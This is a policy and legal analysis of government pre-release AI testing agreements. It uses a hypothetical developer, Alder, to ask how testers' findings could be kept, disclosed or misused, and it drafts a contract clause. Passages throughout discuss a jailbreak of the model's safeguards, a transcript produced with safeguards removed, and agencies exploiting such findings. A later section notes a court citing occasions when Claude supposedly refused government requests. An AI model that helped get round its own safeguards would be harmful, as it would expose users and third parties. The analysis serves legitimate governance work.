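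The transcript is harder to restrict, because a reader gets most of its value just by reading it. An engineer who reads it to find out how dangerous the model is will learn the same solution as an engineer who wants a better weapon. Both could truthfully say they were improving the government's understanding of AI capabilities, which is another of NIST's stated purposes. A rule that allowed the first use and prohibited the second would have to cover what the engineers did after reading the transcript.

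One stated purpose of NIST's tests is "voluntary product improvements", but the jailbreak is useful to the intelligence agency only until Alder fixes it. The agency therefore has a reason to ask the testers to delay their report or leave something out. It might want the jailbreak because its own contract with Alder prohibits the work it has in mind.

The flaw creates the same conflict with higher stakes, because it exposes everyone who uses the office software, and the software's maker doesn't know about the test. The Trump administration has said that it wants flaws repaired. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as establishing a voluntary partnership of government, AI developers and critical infrastructure providers to find and fix them. That is a good sign, but such a program doesn't by itself commit the government to getting every flaw it learns of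 repaired.

Both governments also have published procedures for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in the United States and the Equities Process in the United Kingdom. Alder's flaw might well go through one of them. The hacking unit would then have to argue for keeping the flaw, but it could win, because both procedures allow officials to decide that way.

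Under the template, officials who used Alder's model to search for a flaw to exploit would be in breach. But if the model found the same flaw in an ordinary test, the hacking unit could exploit it without using the model again, and the template does not expressly prohibit that. Whether there is a breach therefore depends on why the testers ran the exercise, and an outsider would have great trouble proving an improper purpose.

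Other laws still apply to the hacking itself. An American agency needs legal authority for the operation, and a British one generally needs a warrant or a minister's authorization. These laws mostly govern who may hack whom, so an agency with authority to enter a network doesn't usually need separate permission to use a flaw that came from a developer's voluntary safety test.

### Whether a limit would help

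The agreements' stated purposes have grown, which is one reason for concern. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes only safety purposes. In it, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the institute's expertise would help "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". By May 2026 NIST was also saying that the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A developer that agreed to a safety check in 2024 might reasonably wonder what purpose will be added next.

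The new wording is good evidence that the government uses results for more than safety, but weak evidence that anybody uses them for hacking. Officials can tell whether American models are ahead of Chinese ones from the scores alone, without using jailbreaks.

The argument based on removed safeguards is better. The testers, and anyone they share the transcript with, can read answers that Alder's product would refuse to give customers. Early access also gives them a head start of several weeks. Both the Semafor columnist and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute took seriously the possibility that the government would exploit what it finds.

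One objection to restricting the use of test results is that agencies can test released models themselves. Six weeks after Alder's test, the intelligence agency could open an account and look for its own jailbreak. It would probably find one with enough time and money, and no testing agreement would apply. The government may also have other routes to the most capable hacking models. Freedom Bunker quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in May that Anthropic's Mythos was "a separate national security moment", which officials were handling across the government. If an agency already has a model that finds software flaws, restricting its use of test results won't stop it from finding more.

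The reply works well for the score, which anyone can roughly reproduce after the launch. It works fairly well for the jailbreak, but Alder's engineers helped the testers by describing how the filters operate, and they would presumably have been less helpful if they had expected an intelligence agency to use the results. The reply fails for the transcript, since the version without safeguards never goes on sale, and for any model that the developer decides not to release.

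A second objection is that governments need to know what these models can do. If a clause allowed officials to use results only to help Alder repair its product, the institute couldn't warn hospitals that a new kind of attack was coming, or tell a rival developer that the same jailbreak probably worked on its model. Ministers deciding whether to regulate would have to ignore the best evidence they had. This objection is strong against a clause with a very narrow list of purposes, but weak against one that lets officials learn whatever they like from the results while forbidding them to use the results to break into anything.

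Developers can partly protect themselves by choosing what to hand over, though the maker of the office software has no choice at any stage. Participation in the White House framework is voluntary, and a commentary on Mondaq quotes the order's disclaimer that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If Alder distrusts the government, it can keep back the version without safeguards. But Alder makes that choice before the test, so it can't withhold a jailbreak that government testers discover, and it may not even know about it.

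Alder also has less reason to bargain over the flaw than over the jailbreak. Alder gets the blame if somebody exploits the jailbreak and its product misbehaves, but the victims of the flaw would be another company's customers. So even a developer that negotiates hard for its own interests may leave the most dangerous of the four results unprotected.

The secret terms may already limit how recipients use the results. NIST has agreed to limit its use of companies' material in other contracts, and the June 2026 order provides for some kind of "use" requirement on access to covered frontier models. The limits under that order may not be very strict, however, because the NSA helped design the framework and is one of the agencies most likely to want to use a jailbreak or a flaw. Its involvement doesn't make the framework a bad one, since the NSA also defends government networks and knows better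 than most agencies how people misuse such things. But outsiders can't check how it handled the conflict of interest.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a member of the TRAINS Taskforce. It spent most of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's Claude models. The dispute was about the use of a model, not test results, but it is the best public evidence of how the department treats a developer's restrictions.

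The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

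After the talks collapsed, President Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

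Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes, and it won one case and lost the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco called the government's record "slim" and struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that the law applies to what a company does, whatever its reasons.

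The majority needed fairly little evidence that Anthropic could interfere. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. They also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

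Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

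Michael was still defending the designation on CNBC on 20 November, saying "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the company's petition. Both accounts could be right if he meant the terms that were still in place when the talks failed. The department also has sympathizers outside government, such as Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a "mission-critical" system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

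The department treated two restrictions as a threat to national security and took action against a major American company over them. This does not necessarily mean the department would reject every limit on test results, but a developer that saw this happen might decide not to ask for a use restriction at all.

But Thayer's argument doesn't apply well to test results. A model can refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and its maker may be able to change how it behaves. A transcript can't interrupt an operation this way, and although Alder can fix its product, it can't disable a jailbreak description on a government computer. A restriction on test results therefore depends entirely on officials keeping their word. It doesn't give the developer control over military equipment, which was the danger that persuaded the appeals court.

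The Pentagon also worked under Anthropic's usage policy for about six months before it demanded a change, so it has accepted limits at least once. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which might agree to terms that the Pentagon dislikes. Sharing results with the Pentagon would be harder, because the institute would have to ask it to accept the same terms.

### A model use clause

The arguments above support a clause that lets officials learn freely from test results but bars them from using the results to attack anyone. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* is a reasonable starting point. Under that agreement, the agency "shall only use" a company's software and access credentials for the named research. The draft below extends that wording to the testers' findings.

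1. Permitted purposes. Recipients shall use test results only to measure the model's capabilities and risks, to help the developer repair its safeguards, to inform government policy on AI, and to get flaws in other software repaired.
2. Barred uses. No recipient may use test results to enter a computer system without its owner's permission, to build a weapon, or to get around the safeguards of a model in public use, except in tests the developer has agreed to. This bar does not cover information that the recipient can show it already had or found independently.
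3. Named recipients. Only the people and agencies listed in the schedule may receive test results, and taking part in a test counts as receiving them. The institute shall tell the developer before adding anyone to the list. Nothing here limits an employee's legal right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.
4. Later recipients. Nobody may pass on test results until the new recipient has accepted this clause in writing. The institute remains responsible for what its contractors do.
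5. Audit. The institute shall record who opens or receives test results. A reviewer with the necessary security clearance shall check the records every year and tell the developer of any breach.

In Alder's case, part 1 would change little for the trade officials, because comparing companies is a way of informing policy. It would stop purchasing officials from using the score to choose a supplier. Whether export control officials could act against Alder based on the score is less clear, and the two sides should settle that in the text. Alder would like a flat ban on using results in enforcement, but the government has a good reason to refuse. Under such a ban, a regulator who learned from the results that a model was about to cause serious harm could not use them to take enforcement action.

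Part 1 also allows officials to get the office software repaired but doesn't require them to. An institute could leave the flaw unreported for a year without breaching the clause. To prevent this, a developer or government would have to add a duty to tell the software's maker by a deadline.

Part 2 has the largest effect because it rules out requests from the intelligence agency and the hacking unit. It also rules out the defense laboratory's request, although that bar would be difficult to enforce because an engineer can't unlearn what he has read. No agency with its own hackers would sign without the exception for independent discovery, since reading one of the institute's reports could otherwise bar it from using a flaw it had known about for years. The exception could be abused, so the agency must prove that it applies.

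Under part 3, an NSA analyst who helps run the test becomes a recipient from the first day, even if nobody sends her agency a report. Alder would learn her agency's name in advance and could object or hold back the version without safeguards. The draft doesn't give Alder a veto. A veto would suit the developer, but it could keep out the only people able to judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons was dangerous. The sentence on reporting wrongdoing follows a provision in the ARIA agreement. Without that sentence, the clause could be used to silence an official who discovered that an agency was breaking part 2.

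Part 4 applies when the institute wants to send the jailbreak to UK AISI, or to the defense laboratory for a permitted purpose such as measuring the risk. Each recipient would first have to accept the bars. The Pentagon might well refuse. It would then get nothing from the institute, but could still seek results through its own partnerships with developers. The sentence on contractors also comes from the ARIA agreement, under which NIST stays responsible for its obligations even when it delegates the work. That sentence matters here because contractors run some of the laboratories in the taskforce.

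The audit in part 5 would be more useful for the flaw than for the jailbreak. Anyone who tries the jailbreak on the live product must use Alder's servers, where Alder's monitoring may catch it. If the hacking unit uses the flaw, it does so on a foreign network that Alder will never see, and it can claim it found the flaw itself. The access records would at least show whether anyone in the unit had opened the test report first.

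## How long results are kept and who can obtain them

The clause drafted above has no deadline for deleting test results, and neither government appears to have published one for its AI tests. Alder's jailbreak loses most of its value once Alder fixes it, but the transcript that helps with a weapons problem will be just as helpful in ten years to anyone who breaks into the institute's files. Still, the institutes need to keep old results to judge whether a new model is more capable, and the transcript is the best evidence of what happened if a developer disputes a finding.

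The 30-day limit in the White House framework applies only to the government's early access to a model. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, doesn't limit how long officials may keep what they learn in that time. If the high-security environments described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) hold the government's own copies of models, someone has to delete them afterward, but Axios' sources didn't describe that step.

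If a testing agreement doesn't mention retention, the general law on government records applies.

### Federal records law

US agencies must keep their records unless the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, approves their destruction. Federal records law covers recorded information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business, so it can apply to a developer's documents as well as the testers' transcripts. Before approving destruction, the Archivist considers the agency's own need for the records, the rights of the government and of private people directly affected, and any historical value, according to the National Archives' *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2020).

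Agencies usually get this approval in advance for whole categories of records, through schedules that set how long to keep each one. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* sets out an agency-wide NIST schedule for research project files and notebooks. The schedule covers records in any medium that NIST staff or project teams create for particular research projects, which describes AI test results fairly well.

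NIST might not file every transcript that way, though. A separate, government-wide schedule lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records when they no longer need them. These are records that staff use only to produce a later record. A transcript might qualify if it was used only to produce a score, but not if it was evidence for a decision, such as a finding that a model is too dangerous to release. NIST could therefore keep similar transcripts for very different periods, depending on how staff classify them.

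These rules can conflict with a promise to delete results. Suppose Alder's agreement requires the institute to delete all transcripts after 60 days, but the approved schedule requires it to keep them for years. An agreement can't override a statute, so the institute would have to keep the transcripts. A careful lawyer would therefore promise only that the institute will delete them as soon as the law allows. Alternatively, NIST could ask the Archivist to approve a shorter period for AI tests. The National Archives invites public comment on proposed schedules, so outsiders would also learn how long the institute keeps results without seeing any company's agreement.

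Alder could avoid some of the problem by keeping sensitive files on its own computers and letting testers view them there. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that raw data from a government-funded study were not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, because the researchers held the data and the agency had never obtained them. The case concerned disclosure, but viewing files on Alder's computers would also limit retention, since an institute can't keep a file it never had. The testers would still need their own notes to support their findings.

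### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can ask a US agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company but not a federal agency. Alder's description of its filters would therefore qualify, but it is less clear that a score produced by government testers would. In 1969 a federal court in New York held that the exemption did not cover the results of the Veterans Administration's own tests of hearing aids. Alder could reply that its score reveals something about a confidential product it supplied, though this argument would be stronger before the product's launch than after it.

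The government made much the same distinction in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it claimed Exemption 4 for 28 of the 30 records, but not for the framework itself. The 28 records were emails and one letter to AI companies, and they identified the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that the exemption applied because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to it.

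The lawsuit also shows how slowly such requests can go. Protect Democracy had asked for fast processing of its August request, but the National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The refusal came 12 weeks after the request and, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

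Protect Democracy argued that the executive order classifies only the method for measuring a model's hacking ability, not the framework. Even if a court accepts that argument, it won't help someone who asks for test results, because results from a classified benchmarking process would presumably be classified too.

The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. Unlike the other disclosure laws discussed here, the act expressly limits agencies to using what they receive for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity and dealing with certain serious crimes and physical dangers. If Alder gave the institute a list of its known vulnerabilities under the act, an intelligence agency would have trouble justifying using that list to get around Alder's safeguards. But the limit applies to information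 provided to the government, so it probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak that government testers found. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, although the government was still citing it a month later.

### The five-year rule and the Trade Secrets Act

Congress partly filled the gap in Exemption 4 for CRADAs. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7)(A), an agency may not disclose confidential commercial information it gets from a company under a CRADA. Under part (B), a federal laboratory may also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years after they are developed, if they would count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information had a company supplied them.

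The federal claims court's opinion in *Hitkansut LLC v. United States* describes an earlier case, *DeLorme*, in which a court let the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration use part (B) to withhold "raster" compilations, a type of digital image, that the agency had produced itself. A jailbreak would probably qualify too, because Alder would have kept it confidential if its own engineers had found it.

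Part (B) allows the laboratory to withhold the results but doesn't require it to, so Alder would need a promise in its agreement that the institute will withhold them. The rule also applies only to CRADAs, and the current documents with Anthropic and OpenAI apparently aren't CRADAs.

Five years is long enough for most jailbreaks but may be too short for the weapons transcript. A 2021 amendment allows some information to stay protected for up to 30 years. According to DOE's *Interim General Guidance Regarding up to Thirty-Year Protected CRADA Information*, the Energy Department must first find that the information could reasonably need the extra time "to reach commercialization". That test suits a reactor design, but not a dangerous transcript that no one is trying to commercialize. The government would more likely classify the transcript.

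The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, applies under any kind of agreement. It makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The act covers information that an employee learns through an "examination or investigation", which could include a jailbreak that testers discover for Alder's filters. Trying the jailbreak on the live product wouldn't count as disclosure. An official who sends it to another agency has probably disclosed it, but could argue that the law allows agencies to share what they need for their work. The act mostly covers federal officers and employees, so it may not reach contractors such as the Battelle staff who run one of the taskforce's laboratories.

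### The British rules

UK AISI belongs to a government department, so its files are public records under the Public Records Act 1958. Departments choose which records to preserve permanently, with guidance from the UK's National Archives, and normally transfer those by the time they are 20 years old. They can destroy other records when they no longer need them. Unlike US agencies, they don't need an archivist's legal approval for each category of records they destroy, so UK AISI could more easily keep a promise to delete. But it can't use such a promise to avoid answering a pending information request, because destroying information to stop someone getting what they are entitled to is a criminal offense.

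The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets the institute refuse requests on several grounds:

- **Confidence (section 41).** This covers information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that somebody could sue over.
- **Commercial interests (section 43).** This covers trade secrets and anything whose release would be likely to harm a business. Officials have to weigh the harm against the public interest.
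- **National security (section 24).** Officials must weigh the public interest here too.
- **Security bodies (section 23).** This covers information that came from, or relates to, listed bodies such as GCHQ. Officials needn't show any harm or weigh the public interest.

Section 41 has the same gap as the American Exemption 4. It doesn't cover testers' own findings, because testers don't obtain those from someone else. Under Section 43, British officials can consider the harm to Alder regardless of who produced the result. Section 23 is the most powerful of the four. If GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre helped with a test, UK AISI could probably refuse to release even a harmless part of the report that related to the Centre's work.

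The table applies these rules to a journalist who asks for Alder's four results after the launch.

| Result | Best ground for refusing in the US | Best ground for refusing in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The five-year rule, if the agreement is a CRADA. Otherwise a weak claim under Exemption 4. | Commercial interests, though the public interest might favor release. |
| Weapons transcript | Classification. | National security. |
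| Jailbreak | The five-year rule or classification. Exemption 4 for parts that repeat Alder's secrets. | Commercial interests or national security. |
| Office software flaw | Classification. | National security, or the security bodies exemption if GCHQ was involved. |

None of these grounds determines what officials do with a result after refusing the journalist. The English law of confidence, on which section 41 depends, covers unauthorized use of confidential information as well as disclosure under the usual test, from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969). Alder would have an argument if a department used the description of its filters for an unrelated purpose, but a weaker one if the department used a jailbreak that the testers found without that description.

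### The European Union's deletion rule

Under Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers under the act. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete them once they are no longer needed for the purpose they were obtained for.

The deletion paragraph appears to cover general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, although it refers to the risks of "AI systems". Article 78 names the European Commission, which supervises those models, and refers to the exercise of its powers. Articles 53 and 55, which set developers' duties for general-purpose models, also apply Article 78 to the information developers hand over. The Commission can evaluate such a model itself under Article 92, including through its source code.

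Article 78 has advantages for a developer over the American and British rules. Its confidentiality duty covers information that officials obtain "in carrying out their tasks", which is broad enough to include what testers find. Its deletion duty also ties retention to a purpose, so an authority would have trouble justifying keeping Alder's transcript for an unrelated future project. However, the article sets no deadline for deletion, and an authority could argue that it needs old results to compare with new models for as long as it supervises the company. The article also doesn't expressly forbid using results for a second purpose while the first is still current.

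The comparison is a little unfair to the other two governments, because the EU's rule limits officials who can demand information and fine a company that refuses. Anthropic can decline to give the US institute a model, so Congress has had less reason to write such a limit into law. A voluntary agreement could copy the EU's wording, although the US institute would still have to follow its records schedules.

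### What the institutes have published

Outsiders can most easily get the results that an institute chooses to publish. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of two American models, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Members of Congress have cited more recent American reports, which are about Chinese models. Republican senator Ted Budd cited CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek models in a letter (Budd, 2026). Democratic congressman Ro Khanna's letter cited a July 2026 assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI produced with UK AISI (Khanna, 2026). The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

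The obvious explanation for this pattern is that CAISI needs American developers' goodwill to see their next models before release. Readers of the published reports therefore learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones, regardless of which models have worse weaknesses.

UK AISI has sometimes published results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported results for five models identified only by color. This let it describe what current models could do without embarrassing a particular developer, but customers couldn't use the results to choose between products. In his January 2026 answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said the institute "aims to publish results" where commercial and security sensitivities allow, which leaves the decision to officials in each case.

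### The halt of June 2026

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June that officials had stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments while they implemented Executive Order 14409. In the version carried by Hindustan Times, unnamed sources said those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain influence over testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but she neither confirmed nor denied the halt in the quoted statement.

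There was a reasonable case for a short pause, because CAISI could have revealed part of the classified method that the order called for by publishing its own hacking tests. But the instruction reportedly covered model assessments generally, including those unrelated to hacking.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and the science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, but asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

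Budd also took the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because it assigns "such a determination" to the director after a sentence about both setting the threshold for covered models and sharing assessments. The phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. But if Budd is right, an intelligence agency controls whether a developer sees the government's assessment of its own model.

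By the time Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, the White House had finished the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). This weakened the main reason for a temporary halt. Khanna asked why CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments, but his main complaint was narrower. CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, even though the administration's own AI Action Plan had told it to study them and publish its findings "as appropriate".

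His letter is also good evidence that the halt was not total, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, weeks after the reported instruction. The other known exception, the GLM-5.2 assessment, is also about a Chinese model, so officials probably still allowed some reports on Chinese models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, dated the first questions from Congress to August, but Budd had written in June.

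CAISI reportedly kept testing models during the halt, so it was still adding to the results it holds.

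## Whether the agreements can be enforced

A developer that discovered an agency had misused its test results would have to show that the government had broken a promise a court will enforce. The document's title doesn't settle whether a promise is enforceable, because a memorandum of understanding can be a contract and an "agreement" may not be binding. Both governments keep their testing terms secret, so outsiders can work out what would make the terms binding but can't tell whether they are.

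### What makes a promise binding in the United States

Companies usually bring contract claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Francis Allegra (2008), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States*, quoted the test that an appeals court had set out in 1997. Any agreement can be a contract with the government if it meets these requirements:

- Both sides intended to make a contract, which includes an offer and an acceptance.
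- Each side gave something in exchange for what it got, which lawyers call consideration.
- The official who made the agreement had actual authority to bind the government.

Many memoranda aren't enforceable contracts because they don't show an intent to be bound. The parties either state that they don't mean to be bound or write only about what they "plan" or "may" do. A memorandum made up of plans can also lack consideration, because a party that can choose to do nothing hasn't promised the other anything.

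A promise binds the federal government only if the official who made it had actual authority to do so, whereas a court will often hold a private company to a deal made by an employee who merely appeared to have authority. Suppose a senior scientist at the US institute signs a letter promising Alder, the invented developer, that no intelligence agency will see its transcripts. If nobody had given her the authority to make such promises, Alder probably has no contract, even if she was sincere. It is also doubtful that anyone at the Commerce Department could make a binding promise about what the NSA will do.

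*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original US memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". NIST hadn't published the texts, so Jackson may have been explaining what "memorandum" usually means. It is not known whether the renegotiated versions are binding.

A CRADA passes the test more easily. As Allegra explained, Congress created CRADAs in 1986 because many federal laboratories weren't sure they had the legal power to do joint research with companies. The law lets an agency authorize the director of a government-run laboratory to sign, which removes much of the doubt about authority. Each side also contributes something. The laboratory can provide staff, equipment or intellectual property, but it can't pay the company.

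The government has argued that an agreement gives no grounds for a lawsuit if no money changes hands. It made this argument against D'Andrea Brothers, a contractor that was marketing food products and complained that the Marine Corps had publicly disparaged it. The court rejected the argument in 2010, according to Crowell & Moring's *Damages Available For Government Breach of CRADA* (2010).

A CRADA can still lead to a dispute about who is bound. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States*, the company had to argue in 2015 that the government was a party to its CRADA, and that two people who had signed its confidentiality agreements had authority to bind the government. The company complained of unauthorized work on its samples as well as disclosure, which is close to what an AI developer would fear. A developer dealing with a contractor-run laboratory in the TRAINS Taskforce should therefore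 make sure the government itself has signed.

### Spectrum Sciences and the bomb conveyor

The fullest example of a company winning damages for the misuse of its information under a CRADA involves equipment for assembling bombs, not software. Spectrum Sciences, a Florida company, made such equipment. The Air Force used a conveyor from the early 1970s, which could turn out a 500-pound bomb every minute. By the late 1990s, the Air Force was also assembling guided bombs that weighed at least 2,800 pounds. The conveyor's lifting frame could bear only 4,000 pounds, so the conveyor sometimes had to handle these bombs one at a time.

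Spectrum started work on an improved version in early 2000 at its own expense. Nobody knew whether the existing frame could be strengthened or whether the Air Force needed a new design. Spectrum hired the engineer who had designed the original, and he worked out that the frame could carry 6,000 pounds with a modified crossbeam.

Spectrum needed the Air Force's help with testing, and the two signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) in October 2000. The agreement's main confidentiality clause allowed the Air Force to show Spectrum's proprietary information only to employees and contractors who needed it for their duties under the agreement. Spectrum marked nearly all its drawings as proprietary and labeled its prototypes in bright orange paint.

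In late 2002 the Air Force decided to hold a competition to build a new conveyor. It staffed the project partly with people who had worked on the CRADA, although it had others with similar skills. One team member asked Spectrum for pictures to use in a briefing without mentioning the competition. The engineer who wrote the specifications had never worked on such a machine. His superior told him not to look at anything Spectrum had produced, but he went to briefings on Spectrum's work and relied on its finding that the old design could be strengthened.

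Spectrum sent the Air Force an unsolicited offer in February 2003. A lieutenant colonel ordered the contracting officer to leave it unopened, but officials opened and circulated it. The Air Force then published specifications that drew on Spectrum's work, which let Spectrum's competitors read them. One of those competitors, D&D Machinery, won the contract in August.

Spectrum sued a year later. The government mainly argued that the information wasn't proprietary, because some drawings had no label and some details were on Spectrum's website. Only seven of about 100 pages of drawings were unlabeled. One web page the government offered as evidence was saved by the Internet Archive in March 2003, after most of the disclosures Spectrum sued over.

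Judge Allegra ruled for Spectrum. An appendix to the CRADA listed the company's main improvements, and he held that the Air Force had to protect those whether or not a particular drawing was labeled. He also doubted that the labeling rule applied to conversations. An AI developer could likewise list the information it wants protected in an appendix, since its engineers will explain a good deal to testers on calls, which can't be labeled.

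After a second trial, Allegra (2011), in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, awarded Spectrum $1,211,754. He treated its information as an asset that the Air Force had destroyed and estimated what a buyer would have paid for it on 1 January 2003, rather than what Spectrum would have earned if it had won the contract. That value depended on how many conveyors the buyer would have expected to sell, at what price and profit, and on a discount because the income would have been delayed and uncertain.

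| | Spectrum's expert | Government's expert | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyors sold | 162 | 71 | 162 |
| Price of each | $128,206 | $85,499 to $104,548 | $128,206 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Yearly discount rate | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| Value of the information | $1,721,373 | $477,008 | $1,211,754 |

To calculate Spectrum's lost profits, the government's expert counted only the machines the Air Force had ordered by 2008. The court instead used the Air Force's own 2003 estimate, because the later shortfall seemed to result from D&D's trouble building the machine, and D&D had delivered six by the end of 2008. The government took its prices from the bid Spectrum made after its rivals had received Spectrum's designs for free, but the court refused to let the Air Force benefit from a price cut that its own breach had caused. The court rejected Spectrum's claimed 20% profit margin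 because Spectrum had no records to support it.

### Misuse that no competitor sees

An agency that uses Alder's jailbreak on the live product wouldn't publish it to Alder's rivals. *Spectrum* still helps Alder show a breach, because Allegra found that the Air Force had broken the CRADA before any information left the Air Force. It had shown Spectrum's material to officials who didn't need it for the CRADA, and those officials could then use it in the specifications. A need-to-know clause can therefore partly restrict use, because most officials who want to use a secret for another project have to show it to the people on that project. But the clause wouldn't clearly stop an NSA analyst who took part in the test from using the jailbreak herself, because she wouldn't have to tell anyone.

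Alder would also have a weaker claim to the information than Spectrum did, because Spectrum had developed its most important improvements before it signed. The CRADA gave the Air Force a license to use information that Spectrum developed during the joint work, in confidence, "for government purposes". Both sides owned anything they developed jointly. Testers find a jailbreak during the work, often with the developer's help, so under the same terms the agency would probably own a share of it or have a license to use it for government purposes, which plainly include an intelligence operation.

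The hardest part would be proving a loss. In *Spectrum*, the damage came mainly from the release to competitors. If an agency quietly used Alder's jailbreak, Alder would sell as many subscriptions as before. Even after public disclosures, companies have won on breach but recovered no damages. In *Research, Analysis & Development, Inc. v. The United States* (1987), the government had published a summary of a company's confidential technology in a trade journal. The trial court found that this broke an implied promise of secrecy, but that the company had not proved any damages. In *D'Andrea Brothers LLC v. USA* (Firestone, 2013), the last stage of the food products case, the court found that the government had breached its duty of good faith but that the company would have lost the money anyway. D'Andrea got its legal costs and defeated the government's counterclaim.

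A license fee might be a better measure of damages for Alder, because it doesn't depend on a competitor learning anything. To set the fee, a court estimates what the government would have paid for permission if the two sides had negotiated before the misuse. In a case about military healthcare software, the government had a license from a company called 4DD to keep one backup copy but made others without permission. The trial judge awarded 4DD nearly $12.7 million, but the Federal Circuit vacated the judgment, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Copyright Judgment Against U.S. Government* (2026).

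An appeals court vacated at least part of that award in July 2026. National Law Review's *Book of Wisdom Has Limits* (2026) explains that the judge had assumed the imaginary negotiators knew things that came to light only later. For Alder, this means an agency's unexpected success with a jailbreak probably wouldn't raise the price. A more basic difficulty is that 4DD sued for copyright infringement, and Alder has no copyright in a jailbreak that government testers wrote. Alder would have to persuade a judge to use the same method for a broken contract. That request is plausible, because governments already buy ways of breaking into software and these have a market price.

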